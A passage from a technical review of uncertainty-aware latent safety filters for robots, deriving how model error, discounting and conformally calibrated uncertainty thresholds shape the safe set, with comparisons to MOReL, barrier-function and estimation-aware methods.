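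This definition allows two kinds of error. The safe set can exclude states that are harmless but unfamiliar, like the area outside the camera frame in Seo and colleagues' companion experiment with the toy car. It also excludes familiar states that lead only to unfamiliar ones. How far this exclusion spreads depends on whether the robot can stop. Suppose the recordings cover a straight, empty, finite road, and the car drives at constant speed and cannot turn back. It will eventually run out of familiar road, so without discounting, the safe set is empty, although nothing on the road is dangerous. A robot arm that can hold still in a familiar pose doesn't have this problem.

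The safe set can also include states that are familiar but mispredicted. The model predicts with low uncertainty that letting go of the Jenga block returns the arm to rest. If the gripper's rubber has become sticky and drags the tower over, the gripping state is dangerous but still in the safe set. The classifier can cause the same kind of error if the recordings contain a kind of damage that nobody labelled as failure, because the resulting states by definition count as both known-safe and familiar. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that classifying a step as in-distribution does not guarantee that the model predicts it correctly.

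If the filter excludes a harmless state from the safe set, the fallback policy interrupts a task that would have gone well, but if it includes a dangerous state, the tower can fall. More data of the right kind reduces the first error. The filter can still make the second error when the model is confidently wrong, however strictly it treats uncertainty.

### When the set holds for the real robot

So far, the safe set describes only the model. Applying it to the real robot requires a bound on the model's error. Let z⁺ be the latent state that the encoder computes from the next real image, and let η be the largest distance between z⁺ and the prediction f(z, a) over all steps with uncertainty at most ε. Suppose also that W changes by at most L per unit of distance between latent states.

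The filter lets a task action through if its uncertainty is at most ε and W(f(z, a)) > δ. After the real step,

W(z⁺) ≥ W(f(z, a)) − Lη > δ − Lη

If δ is at least Lη, the robot is still in the safe set. This is a standard argument applied to UNISafe's two checks, and Seo and colleagues do not make it. In this argument, the run-time margin δ absorbs the error of one prediction.

Absorbing one error is not enough, however. When the filter rejects the next task action, the fallback policy takes over. Its best action is confident and leads to a predicted state whose W is no lower than the current one, but the real W can still drop by Lη at each step. If δ = 0.1 and Lη = 0.02, W is above 0.08 after the last permitted task action. It is guaranteed to stay above zero for four fallback steps, but not for a fifth. At 15 actions a second, that is about a quarter of a second of protection. For longer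 protection, δ must cover the errors of the whole escape manoeuvre, or the fallback must regain some value at each step.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, work out the second option. They study barrier functions, which, like safety value functions, are non-negative inside a set the robot should not leave. A barrier function h also has to satisfy a condition at every step. In discrete time, with f_π the latent dynamics under a fixed controller, the condition is

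h(f_π(z)) ≥ (1 − α) h(z), with α between 0 and 1

Inside the set, h may shrink by at most a fraction α of its value per step, and outside, where h is negative, it must rise towards zero by at least the same fraction. On the real system, a model error of η can lower h by up to Lη more, where L now bounds how fast h changes, so h(z⁺) ≥ (1 − α) h(z) − Lη. At h = −Lη/α, the required rise per step is Lη, which cancels the largest loss from model error, so h cannot fall any lower.

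Their theorem follows from this. The real states whose latent value h is at least −Lη/α form a set that the system never leaves, provided that all the corresponding latent states are safe. The guarantee therefore requires a margin between the barrier's zero line and the unsafe states, proportional to the model's error. With Lη = 0.02 and α = 0.1, all latent states with h down to −0.2 must be safe, and doubling the model error doubles this margin. Lutkus and colleagues, who write γ for the error, also prove the result in continuous time and for an error measured in the original state space, between the decoded prediction and the true next state.

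The formula also shows why the safety value function leaks. The equation requires that the predicted W not fall under the best fallback action, but it does not require W to rise. This corresponds to α = 0, for which Lη/α has no finite value. In practice, W often does rise under the fallback, for example once a car has passed the closest point to an obstacle.

In a latent filter, it is hard to control how quickly W changes. The classifier's training mostly determines the sign of the margin, so ℓ may switch from clearly positive to clearly negative over a short distance, which makes L large. W can change even faster if nearby latent states drift apart under the same actions.

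What counts as safe also depends on the encoder. Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe real state to it, so one unsafe situation makes every situation with the same latent state count as unsafe. A classifier trained on labelled images does not enforce a rule this strict. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, when safe and unsafe situations share a latent state, the guarantee needs a second margin for how much safety can vary among them.

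Finally, the argument uses the true W, but the filter uses a trained network's estimate of it. If the network overestimates W by up to 0.05, that can use up 0.05 of δ before any model error. The learned fallback policy may also choose suboptimal actions, each of which can lose value.

Seo and colleagues do not claim that UNISafe meets these conditions. Their only formal guarantee is statistical and covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps. They write that the filter does not guarantee zero failures, that the model can be imprecise or biased even on familiar data, and that the separate ensemble may not reflect the model's true uncertainty. They leave the effect of errors in reinforcement learning to future work. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unforeseen disturbs the scene during operation.

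Another gap arises from noise. The characterisation above is exact for a deterministic model, but UNISafe's world model samples its next state at random, so its safety equation optimises for the expected violation, as Seo and colleagues note. If a pull leaves the tower standing with a margin of 1 nine times out of ten and collapses it with a margin of −1 the tenth time, the average margin is 0.8. The filter can therefore rate the pull as safe even though the model predicts both outcomes correctly.

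### MOReL and the HALT state

Forbidding states and actions where a learned model may be wrong is an older idea in offline reinforcement learning. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) changes the learned model to stop a policy from exploiting its errors. The method learns the dynamics from a fixed dataset, then divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learned next-state probabilities are guaranteed to be within a tolerance τ (α in the paper) of the real ones in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

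The method then adds an artificial state called HALT. Every unknown pair leads to HALT, and no action leads out of it. Each step in HALT gives a fixed negative reward, while known pairs keep their learned dynamics and usual rewards. Kidambi and colleagues call the result a pessimistic model, and a planner searches for the best policy in it.

Their main theorem compares the return of any policy π in the pessimistic model, J_p(π), with its return in the real environment, J(π). The return is the expected sum of rewards, discounted by γ. Let R be the largest possible size of a reward, let HALT pay −R per step, and let d₀ be the total variation distance between the real and the learned starting states. Then

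J_p(π) ≤ J(π) + 2R d₀/(1 − γ) + 2γR τ/(1 − γ)²

J_p(π) ≥ J(π) − 2R d₀/(1 − γ) − 2γR τ/(1 − γ)² − 2R E[γ^T]/(1 − γ)

where T is the step at which π first takes an unknown action in the real environment.

The upper bound provides safety because it prevents planning in the pessimistic model from greatly overestimating a policy's real value. The lower bound limits how much the model can underestimate that value, but its last term makes this limit loose for policies that soon enter unknown regions. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, that term is about 181 if the policy takes its first unknown action at step 10 and about 1.3 if it first does so at step 500.

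Returns in that case lie between −100 and 100, and the coefficient of τ is 19,800, so the bound is informative only if τ is below about 0.01. That requires the learned model to be very accurate on every known pair.

As a corollary, the real return of the planner's policy falls short of the best possible by at most the planner's own error, plus twice the terms in d₀ and τ, plus the last term evaluated for the best policy. With enough data the first terms become small, and the remaining gap depends on how soon the best policy leaves the known region. Kidambi and colleagues also show that, with high probability, the learned policy is nearly as good as the one that collected the data, or better. They describe their bounds as close to the best achievable for any offline method. However, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) lists their paper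 among analyses whose bounds are suboptimal, for example in how they grow with the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ).

UNISafe's safe set is a special case of MOReL's construction in which the model is deterministic, every ordinary step has a reward of zero, and known failures lead to HALT along with the unknown steps. The best return from a state is then zero if the robot can avoid HALT forever and negative otherwise, so the states with a best return of zero are exactly the safe set derived above.

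MOReL sums rewards, so with ordinary rewards, enough good steps can outweigh ending up in HALT. This can't happen in UNISafe, which takes a minimum instead of a sum.

The methods also define "known" differently. MOReL's definition includes an accuracy bound, so its theorem can rely on that bound. UNISafe instead checks whether its small predictors agree, which doesn't imply such a bound. Kidambi and colleagues point out that MOReL's detector is also conservative, since it flags states where the model is accurate but its accuracy can't be guaranteed.

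### Keeping to the data without labelled failures

Seo and colleagues cite two earlier methods that keep a system from entering out-of-distribution states: the Lyapunov density models of Kang and colleagues (2022) and the in-distribution barrier functions of Castañeda and colleagues (2023). They object that such methods either treat only safe trajectories as in-distribution or set the limit without a calibrated detector.

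If only safe recordings count as familiar, the classifier's margin no longer affects the safe set, which becomes the largest set of states from which the robot can remain in familiar states. The filter can then detect a failure only if it is unfamiliar. Nobody needs to record or label a collapse, as in Seo and colleagues' corridor test. But the model cannot learn what a collapse looks like as it develops, and the filter cannot distinguish a safe but unusual movement from a dangerous one.

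### Planning inside a certain set

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) comes closest to the reach-avoid version. Its filter, UPSi, protects a robot while it learns. UPSi has no value function. At each step it searches for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the learner proposed. Every state the plan might lead to must satisfy the safety constraints, and the plan must end in a terminal set, where a trusted controller can keep the system indefinitely. The plan must also stay inside the paper's "certain set".

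The certain set contains the pairs of state and action for which an ensemble of networks agrees well enough. For a single state variable, the test is the ratio

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the networks' means)

With a noise variance of 1 and a disagreement variance of 0.25, the ratio is 0.8. If the disagreement variance rises to 4, the ratio falls to 0.2. With several variables, the filter averages the ratios and requires the average to exceed a threshold. Because the scale always runs from 0 to 1, this threshold is easier to interpret than one on the Jensen–Rényi divergence.

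The terminal set starts small and grows backwards from episode to episode. A state joins if it has an allowed action whose possible outcomes all land in the set, and if that state-action pair is in the certain set. This is the same outward construction as in the reach-avoid derivation, except that it covers all the outcomes that noise allows instead of one predicted state. The certain set also grows as the learner gathers data.

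Frauenknecht and colleagues explicitly assume that in familiar states (the certain set), the ensemble's average prediction is correct and its noise estimate is never smaller than the real noise. Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, they prove that the regions they compute contain every state the real system can reach. In latent-filter terms, they assume zero model bias wherever uncertainty is low, which is an even stronger assumption than the bound η.

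They checked the regions by running a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, 100,000 times, and the trajectories stayed inside. The test took the noise bound and smoothness constants as given and assumed that the model stayed within the certain set. The result therefore supports the way the method propagates uncertainty, but it does not test whether agreement implies accuracy.

The version Frauenknecht and colleagues ran during learning drops several of the safeguards, which they say breaks the formal guarantees. On a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated drone with 12 state variables, it violated fewer constraints than an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty constraint, and earned about the same returns. The improvement was larger on the cart-pole and the drone than on the pendulum. They attribute this to model exploitation, which they expect to be worse in higher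 dimensions. None of these systems uses camera images, and the planning problem still converges too slowly for real-time use.

### Enlarging the hazard instead

Uncertainty can be part of the safety margin rather than a separate hazard. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) considers a robot whose dynamics are known but whose position is uncertain because its sensors are noisy. A state estimator gives a best guess of the position and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the likely error. The margin is the distance from the estimated position to the obstacle, minus a multiple (typically three in the experiments) of the estimate's standard deviation in the direction where it is largest.

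With this margin, a poor estimate is treated as a failure only near an obstacle. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, a robot 2 metres from the obstacle still has a margin of 1.1 metres, while one 0.8 metres away counts as having failed. UNISafe counts uncertainty above its threshold as failure at any distance.

The value function also needs Σ as an input, because the next covariance depends on the present one and on where the robot drives, whereas UNISafe's value function doesn't need u as an input. For a toy car with three state variables, that makes nine inputs. The calculation treats each surprising measurement as an opponent's move, within limits that depend on Σ, so that a safe state stays safe under any measurements within those limits.

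If the estimator's error is Gaussian with covariance Σ, a positive value guarantees that the robot is outside the obstacle with at least a fixed probability, which is 98.9% in two dimensions with a multiple of three. The guarantee holds at each instant, not over a whole run. The robot can have up to a 1.1% chance of being inside the obstacle at each instant, so adding these chances over 100 instants can give more than 100%, which does not bound the risk for the run. Paudel and Borquez say they do not establish such a bound.

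In one test, a simulated car drives away from a beacon and past an obstacle, and its position measurements become noisier as it gets farther from the beacon. A filter that treated the estimate as exact collided in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. The estimation-aware filter had no collisions, and neither did a simpler filter that always added the margin for the largest covariance. The simpler filter intervened in 49% of time steps, though, compared with 29% for the estimation-aware one. A fixed margin based on the typical uncertainty at the obstacle did nearly as well, colliding in three runs and changing the car's steering less than the estimation-aware filter did. So in this test, most of the benefit came from having a reasonable margin, and a smaller part came from letting the margin vary.

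Enlarging the hazard avoids the first of UNISafe's errors, since open ground stays safe even if the robot knows its position only roughly. But it relies on two conditions that a latent filter doesn't meet. The uncertainty is in metres, like the distance to the obstacle, so one can be subtracted from the other. And the true position is probably near the estimate, whereas a hallucinated latent state can be arbitrarily far from what really happens. The method also needs a hazard to enlarge, and in the corridor test the classifier had none.

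## How does the threshold change the safe set?

UNISafe's safe set is the largest set of known-safe states in which the robot can stay forever using only confident actions, meaning actions with an uncertainty of at most ε. Raising ε never removes states from this set. An action that is confident at 0.5 is also confident at 0.6, so a robot that can stay in the set under the stricter threshold can do the same under the looser one. The set's size need not change smoothly with ε, since a small change in ε can leave the set unchanged or empty it.

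### A loop that breaks

Take six known-safe states, A to F, in which the robot can take only these steps, listed with their uncertainty:

A→B 0.2, B→C 0.3, C→A 0.5, D→B 0.4, E→D 0.1, F→E 0.6, F→known failure 0.05

At ε = 0.6, every step is confident. The robot can circle through A, B and C forever, and it can reach that loop from D, E and F, so all six states are safe. At ε = 0.5, the step from F to E is too uncertain. The only confident action left in F leads to the known failure, so F is no longer safe, but the other five states still are.

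At ε = 0.45, the step from C to A is no longer confident either, so C has no confident action and drops out of the safe set. B leads only to C, A and D lead only to B, and E leads only to D, so they drop out too. The safe set is then empty, although five of the seven steps are still confident.

E's next step has an uncertainty of only 0.1, but E drops out of the safe set because of a step three moves later. A monitor that checked only the next step would not flag E.

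A robot that moves forever among finitely many states must eventually revisit one. A state is therefore safe only if the robot can get from it into a loop, with every step on the route and in the loop having uncertainty of at most ε. The loop can no longer be used once ε falls below the highest uncertainty of any step in it. States A to E all rely on the same loop. A state's critical threshold is the lowest ε at which it is safe, which is 0.5 for A to E and 0.6 for F.

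The safety values change much less than the set does. With κ = 1, a classifier margin of 1 in all six states and −1 in the known failure, the equation for W gives:

| ε | W in A to E | W in F | Safe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | A to F |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | A to E |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.15 | none |

Changing the threshold ε changes each state's value by at most κ times as much, because ε enters every plan's score only through κ(ε − u). But when many states share a bottleneck, their values cross zero together, so a small change in ε can move all of them into or out of the safe set. If a learned critic is off by 0.05, the second and third rows are indistinguishable by its values.

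A second loop makes the safe set less sensitive to the threshold. If the robot could also wait in B with an uncertainty of 0.1, then A, B, D and E would stay safe at ε = 0.45 and only C would drop out. A robot arm has a short, low-uncertainty loop like this almost everywhere because it can hold still.

### The two extremes

Once ε reaches the score's upper bound (log 10, or about 2.30, for the ten networks in the car experiments), UNISafe becomes LatentSafe, which uses only known failures. The filter then assigns high values to imagined jumps out of danger again.

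If ε is below the score of every step, no action counts as confident and no state is safe. The filter then overrides every action the task policy proposes. This does not protect the robot, because the fallback actions also score above ε and the value function identifies no safe state to steer toward. The six-state example shows that the safe set can be empty even when ε is well above the lowest score.

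Far less extreme thresholds cause a milder version of the same problem. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a filter calibrated to rarely accept a failure also rejects safe cases.

The later filter by Seo and Bajcsy also bounds how far a simulated adversary may push the predicted next state. Widening this bound gives the adversary more options, so it can only shrink the safe set. Lowering ε or widening this bound therefore makes the filter more cautious. In their example, a disturbance can flip the sign of a car's steering command at any moment. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe because there is no turn to flip, but an adversary with too wide a bound can produce an implausible prediction in which the car turns into the obstacle, and the filter then rejects a safe action.

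### Moving the threshold by 0.3

Seo and colleagues measured the effect of ε in their corridor test, where the training data contain no failures and uncertainty alone has to mark the unsafe states. They moved the threshold 0.3 up and 0.3 down from the value ε̂ that their calibration had chosen, and compared each value function with the exact safe set. Safe states are the positives:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Share of "safe" verdicts that are correct |
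|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε̂ − 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.909 | 0.957 |
| ε̂ | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.941 | 0.944 |
| ε̂ + 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.712 | 0.609 |

Each increase in the threshold makes the filter call more states safe, both rightly and wrongly, as nesting predicts. The figures imply that about 47 of every 100 test states are truly safe. Per 100 states, the calibrated filter wrongly accepts about three and wrongly rejects about three. The lower threshold leads it to wrongly accept two and wrongly reject seven, and the higher one leads it to wrongly accept 30 and wrongly reject one.

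Seo and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry, but the maximum over actions in the safety equation may be the reason. If one steering command at the corridor's edge leads to an imagined jump back inside with a score below ε, the state at the edge looks safe, and so does every state from which the car could reach it. A truly safe state is excluded only if all of its confident routes fail, and in an open corridor the car has many. Wrongly accepting one transition can therefore distort the safe set more than wrongly rejecting many good ones.

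The threshold's effect on the safe set also depends on where the scores lie. The calibration places ε̂ near the top of the scores for familiar steps, so the steps just above it are mostly unfamiliar. The true-negative rate falls from 0.95 to 0.43, which suggests that many of the steps that should have blocked the way out score less than 0.3 above ε̂.

The test also makes a loose threshold look more dangerous than it would be with a failure classifier trained on good labels, which would catch some of the failures that the uncertainty term misses. A strict threshold can also remove many safe states. In the six-state example, lowering ε by 0.05 removes all of them because there is only one loop.

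A shift of 0.3 in the threshold ε is 13% of the range from zero to log 10, but that percentage understates the change because the score is not proportional to disagreement. If two networks have equal noise, their means can be up to two standard deviations apart at a threshold of 0.38 and up to 4.2 at 0.68. The same shift near zero would cover a smaller range of disagreement, so an engineer cannot judge from the number alone whether a change in ε is small.

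The corridor results measure how well the value function classifies states. Seo and colleagues report no driving results for the two shifted thresholds, so the test does not show how many of the thirty wrongly accepted states would have led to a crash.

### An older experiment with the same trade-off

Kidambi and colleagues varied this kind of threshold in 2020 for MOReL, the offline method that sends unknown actions to an artificial HALT state. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward mainly by moving forward. An action counted as unknown if the predictions of any two of four learned models differed by more than the threshold. The threshold was a multiple of the largest disagreement between the models on the training data. In this test, an unknown action ended the run without a further penalty.

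| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the data | Return in the pessimistic model | Return in the real environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| no threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Kidambi and colleagues got the best real return from the strictest threshold that still treats all the training data as known. They explain that a stricter threshold ends runs so often and so abruptly that the planner has trouble improving its policy, while a looser one makes planning easy but lets the policy exploit errors in the model. Without a threshold, the model predicted a return of 3,656, but the robot got 2,810.

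The pessimistic model underestimates the real return at thresholds up to 1 and overestimates it from 5 on. The paper recommends more pessimism when the overestimate is substantial, and less when the planner struggles. In principle, the best return in the pessimistic model should not fall as the threshold rises, so the drop from 3,543 to 3,246 probably reflects imperfect planning. The differences among the middle rows may also be partly noise, since the table gives one average per threshold without error bars.

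The strictest threshold did the most harm on Hopper, whereas the loosest did the most harm in the corridor. One reason is that Hopper's return counts forward progress, which a strict threshold prevents, while the corridor test scores only whether the filter classifies states correctly. Kidambi and colleagues also tuned MOReL's hyperparameters by running policies in the environment itself. This is practical when the robot is simulated, but less so for a safety filter when each bad threshold topples a tower.

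### How κ and γ change the effective threshold

Without discounting, κ has no effect on the safe set. With a discount factor γ below 1, it does. Consider again the tower that was certain to collapse in n steps, whose discounted value was 1 − 2γⁿ. If the violation instead has depth c, meaning a margin of −c, and lies k steps ahead of states with margin 1, the same calculation gives

V = 1 − γ^k (1 + c)

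V becomes positive once γ^k is below 1/(1 + c), and from that distance the state counts as safe. The table gives that distance for the two ends of UNISafe's training schedule:

| Depth of the violation, c | Steps ahead at which it no longer counts, γ = 0.85 | Steps ahead at which it no longer counts, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6,932 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 954 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Shallow violations affect fewer earlier steps than deep ones. At γ = 0.85, a violation of depth 0.1 does not remove even the previous step from the safe set, because V is already positive there (0.065). Under the growing penalty, a step just over the uncertainty threshold is a shallow violation, since its depth is κ(u − ε). A known failure to which the classifier assigns a clearly negative margin affects more earlier steps.

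One can read the same formula as a higher threshold for distant steps. With margins of 1 along the way, an uncertain step k steps ahead makes V negative only if

u > ε + (γ^(−k) − 1)/κ

With κ = 10 and γ = 0.85, the uncertainty score five moves ahead must exceed ε by 0.125 for the value function to count the current state as unsafe. At twenty moves the required excess is 2.48, which is impossible for the five-network filters because their score cannot go above 1.61. With γ = 0.9999, the required excess at twenty moves is only 0.0002. Early in training, when γ is low, the value function therefore counts many states as safe because discounting nearly removes the effect of distant uncertain steps, and later training has to lower those values.

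A larger κ makes each violation deeper and slows the forgetting. The flat penalty of −κ has this effect at every uncertain step, however narrowly the uncertainty exceeds ε. But a large κ also makes the margin change steeply near the threshold, which makes W harder to learn and more sensitive to errors in the predicted state.

### Why δ cannot replace ε

Training uses ε on every imagined step, so ε affects both the value function and the fallback policy. The run-time margin δ determines only how early the fallback policy takes over.

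Agrawal and colleagues prove that subtracting a constant from the margin in every state lowers the value function by the same constant everywhere. Requiring W > δ therefore has the same effect as requiring a classifier margin above δ in every state of the plan and, under the growing penalty, lowering the uncertainty threshold ε by δ/κ at every step. With δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, ε falls by 0.05, but the robot also has to keep further away from known failures. Under the flat penalty, a small δ does not change the uncertainty threshold.

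Raising δ also cannot fix a value function trained on hallucinated steps, because it can give a dangerous state as high a value as a harmless one, and then no single threshold separates them. When Seo and colleagues replayed recorded Jenga failures, they set δ to 0.05 for UNISafe and 0.2 for LatentSafe, because LatentSafe's values were inflated. Even with the higher threshold, LatentSafe chose uncertain actions and failed to intervene at the right moment.

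### Changing ε after training

An engineer can quickly change ε in the first run-time check, which looks only at the proposed step, but the critic's values still reflect the old threshold. In the six-state example, suppose the critic was trained at ε = 0.6 and the engineer lowers the run-time threshold to 0.45, with δ = 0. In B, the step to C passes because its uncertainty is 0.3 and the critic still gives C a value of 0.1. In C, the only action has an uncertainty of 0.5, so the filter rejects it, and the fallback policy has no alternative. A critic trained at 0.45 would have given every state a negative value.

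A consistent change of ε therefore requires retraining the critic and the actor, which takes 200,000 iterations in the manipulation tasks. The world model and the ensemble do not depend on ε, so they can be reused.

AnySafe, the filter by Agrawal and colleagues, handles a related change without retraining because its critic takes an encoded image of the forbidden outcome as an extra input. During training, each imagined run uses a random image from the recorded data as the outcome to avoid. A separate threshold on similarity to the image of the forbidden outcome sets the size of the forbidden region, and by the theorem, the user can change this threshold after training.

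A simulated car experiment tested this with one trained filter and three thresholds, calibrated for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. The car's closest approach to the centre averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 metres respectively, and balanced accuracy was between 0.917 and 0.942. The theorem assumes a perfect value function, but the learned one's errors were small enough here for the thresholds to work as intended.

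The theorem does not apply to changes in ε, because ε shifts only one of the two terms in UNISafe's margin. With ℓ = 0.6, κ = 1, ε = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the margin is min{0.6, 0.5} = 0.5. Raising ε by 0.3 gives min{0.6, 0.8} = 0.6, so the margin rises by only 0.1. A change in ε shifts the whole value function by a constant only where the classifier's margin never determines the minimum, as in the corridor test.

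AnySafe's conditioning could still carry over to the threshold if a critic took ε as an extra input and trained on values from the whole range of the score. That input is one number, whereas AnySafe's critic takes an entire encoded image. AnySafe's results suggest that the loss of accuracy would be modest, since its balanced accuracy was 0.942, against 0.965 for a filter trained on a single fixed constraint. But when Agrawal and colleagues restricted the training constraints to nine typical examples, balanced accuracy fell to 0.845, so the critic would probably need training on many thresholds. Neither they nor Seo and colleagues test a critic conditioned on ε.

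Another possibility, also untested in these papers, is to learn each state's critical threshold directly. Let B be a number above the highest possible score, and define

E(z) = B if ℓ(z) < 0, and otherwise E(z) = minₐ max{ D(z, a), E(f(z, a)) }

where the solution wanted is the smallest one that is nowhere below the lowest possible score. E(z) is then the uncertainty of the worst step on the most familiar safe route, 0.5 for states A to E and 0.6 for F. The safe set for any ε consists of the states where E(z) ≤ ε, so one trained function would serve every threshold. The drawback is that E ignores how close a state is to a known failure until the classifier's margin turns negative. The fallback policy would always take the most familiar route, even if a slightly less familiar one stayed much further from danger.

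*When World Models Lie* describes a filter that adapts its caution while the robot is running, without changing the trained value function. It compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It uses these errors to build a set of plausible predictions, then takes the lowest value in that set. As long as the set contains the original prediction, this value cannot exceed the original one, so the filter can be stricter than the trained value function but cannot restore states that a low ε has already removed from the safe set.

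## How is the threshold set from data, and what does that guarantee?

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε̂ in the corridor test from 500 held-out recordings of the car. They used conformal calibration, a statistical method that chooses a threshold so that a stated share of new data of the same kind falls below it. This guarantee doesn't cover the steps the filter needs the threshold for, because they are of a different kind from the recordings.

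### Calibrating without examples of the unfamiliar

Engineers can use labelled examples of danger to limit how often a filter misses one. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a classifier scored how dangerous each proposed push of a ball through a maze was. The researchers took one recorded hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest of these hazards' scores. The filter refused any push that scored at or above the threshold. This keeps the chance of accepting a new hazard of the same kind at or below 2%, and in tests the three filters they built accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of hazards. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated a filter in the same way on recorded spills in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

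Nobody can do this for unfamiliar steps, because nobody has a representative sample of them. If someone recorded a Jenga tower falling in a new direction and added the recording to the training data, that fall would no longer be unfamiliar. An engineer could instead hold such recordings back for calibration, but they would show only the falls that somebody thought to record.

Learning theory also implies that any guarantee about unfamiliar steps needs an assumption about what they look like. A theorem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection cannot work uniformly if familiar and unfamiliar data can lie on any two separate sets of patches in the input space, with no limit on the number of patches. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) contrasts OOD detection, which has no distribution-free theory, with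 ordinary supervised learning, where some guarantees hold whatever the data distribution.

Seo and colleagues do not make this assumption and calibrate only on familiar data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method for detecting outliers using only clean data. The method limits how often the detector flags a clean point, but it does not guarantee how many outliers the detector catches.

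### From recordings to ε

The procedure has two levels, with tolerance α_trans for the steps within a trajectory and α_cal for the trajectories.

1. Hold back N recorded trajectories from the training of the world model and the ensemble.
2. Compute the uncertainty D(z, a) of every step in each of them.
3. For each trajectory, take the (1 − α_trans) quantile of its scores, a value Q that at most a share α_trans of its steps exceed.
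4. Sort the N values of Q and set ε to the ⌈(1 − α_cal)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For the real Jenga arm, N was 30 and both tolerances were 0.10. A 20-second recording at 15 actions per second would have 300 steps, so at most 30 of them would score above its Q. Since 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, ε is the 28th smallest of the 30 Q values.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument about ranks. Suppose the 30 calibration trajectories and one new trajectory are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 31 is equally likely. The new Q is then equally likely to have any of the 31 ranks. It is at most ε if it lands among the lowest 28, which happens with probability 28/31, or 90.3%. The 27th smallest value would give only 27/31, or 87.1%, which is why the formula has N + 1 in it. In general,

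P( at least a share 1 − α_trans of the new trajectory's steps have D(z, a) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α_cal

For Jenga, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps in a new familiar trajectory will score at or below ε.

Because the two tolerances combine, a step picked at random from a random familiar trajectory scores at or below ε with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Seo and colleagues also state a stronger guarantee for single steps, with probability 1 − α_cal, or 90% here, but the two-level procedure doesn't imply it. The true share may well exceed 81%, though, since most trajectories have a Q some way below ε.

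### Why the unit is a whole trajectory

Seo and colleagues reduce each recording to a single number before ranking the recordings, rather than taking the 90% quantile of all the scores, because the steps within a recording depend on each other. If one tower stood slightly askew, hundreds of its scores may be high together, and the next run will have its own tower. Thirty recordings of 300 steps contain 9,000 scores, but those scores are evidence about only 30 pulls. Whole recordings made separately in the same way are much closer to exchangeable than individual steps are.

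Picking one step at random also gives one number per recording. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) do this to calibrate learned safety values in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction*. For UNISafe, this would directly give the 90% guarantee for a random step, but ε would depend on which 30 steps were drawn, and a second draw from the same recordings could change it noticeably.

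Seo and colleagues also considered using the largest score in each trajectory, which corresponds to α_trans = 0. This would make the guarantee easier to use, because with probability at least 1 − α_cal the filter would not flag any step of a familiar trajectory. They rejected the maximum because it gave thresholds too high to catch unfamiliar steps, which they attribute largely to noise in the ensemble's disagreement. They give no figures for this comparison. As an illustration, suppose 299 steps of a recording score between 0.2 and 0.5 and one spikes to 1.4. The maximum is 1.4, while the 90% quantile is below 0.5. If several recordings contain such a spike, ε ends up near 1.4. The five-network score cannot exceed 1.61, so the filter could flag only steps in the narrow range between those two values.

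### How far one calibration set can be off

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one set, which fixes ε and therefore the coverage, the share of all familiar trajectories whose Q is at most ε. If the 30 recordings happen to be unusually smooth, ε is too low and coverage stays below 90% for as long as the filter uses that ε.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, analysed this kind of variation, and Seo and colleagues cite him for the result. Give every familiar trajectory a number between 0 and 1, its percentile in the whole population. The 30 calibration trajectories are then 30 random numbers between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 28th smallest of them. That quantity follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

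coverage ~ Beta(N + 1 − C, C), with C = ⌊(N + 1) α_cal⌋

where the brackets now mean rounding down. For Jenga, C = 3 and the distribution is Beta(28, 3), whose mean is 28/31, or about 0.90. Coverage falls below 0.8 exactly when at least 28 of the 30 recordings come from the lowest 80% of the population. The binomial formula puts the chance of this at 4.4%.

In their appendix, Seo and colleagues print α_trans in the formula for C where α_cal belongs, since C counts trajectories above the threshold and not steps. No number changes, because they set the two tolerances equal in every task. These are the distributions for their three set-ups:

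| Task | N | Both tolerances | ε is the | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is over 5 points below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 500 | 0.05 | 476th smallest | Beta(476, 25) | 0.010 | under 0.01% |
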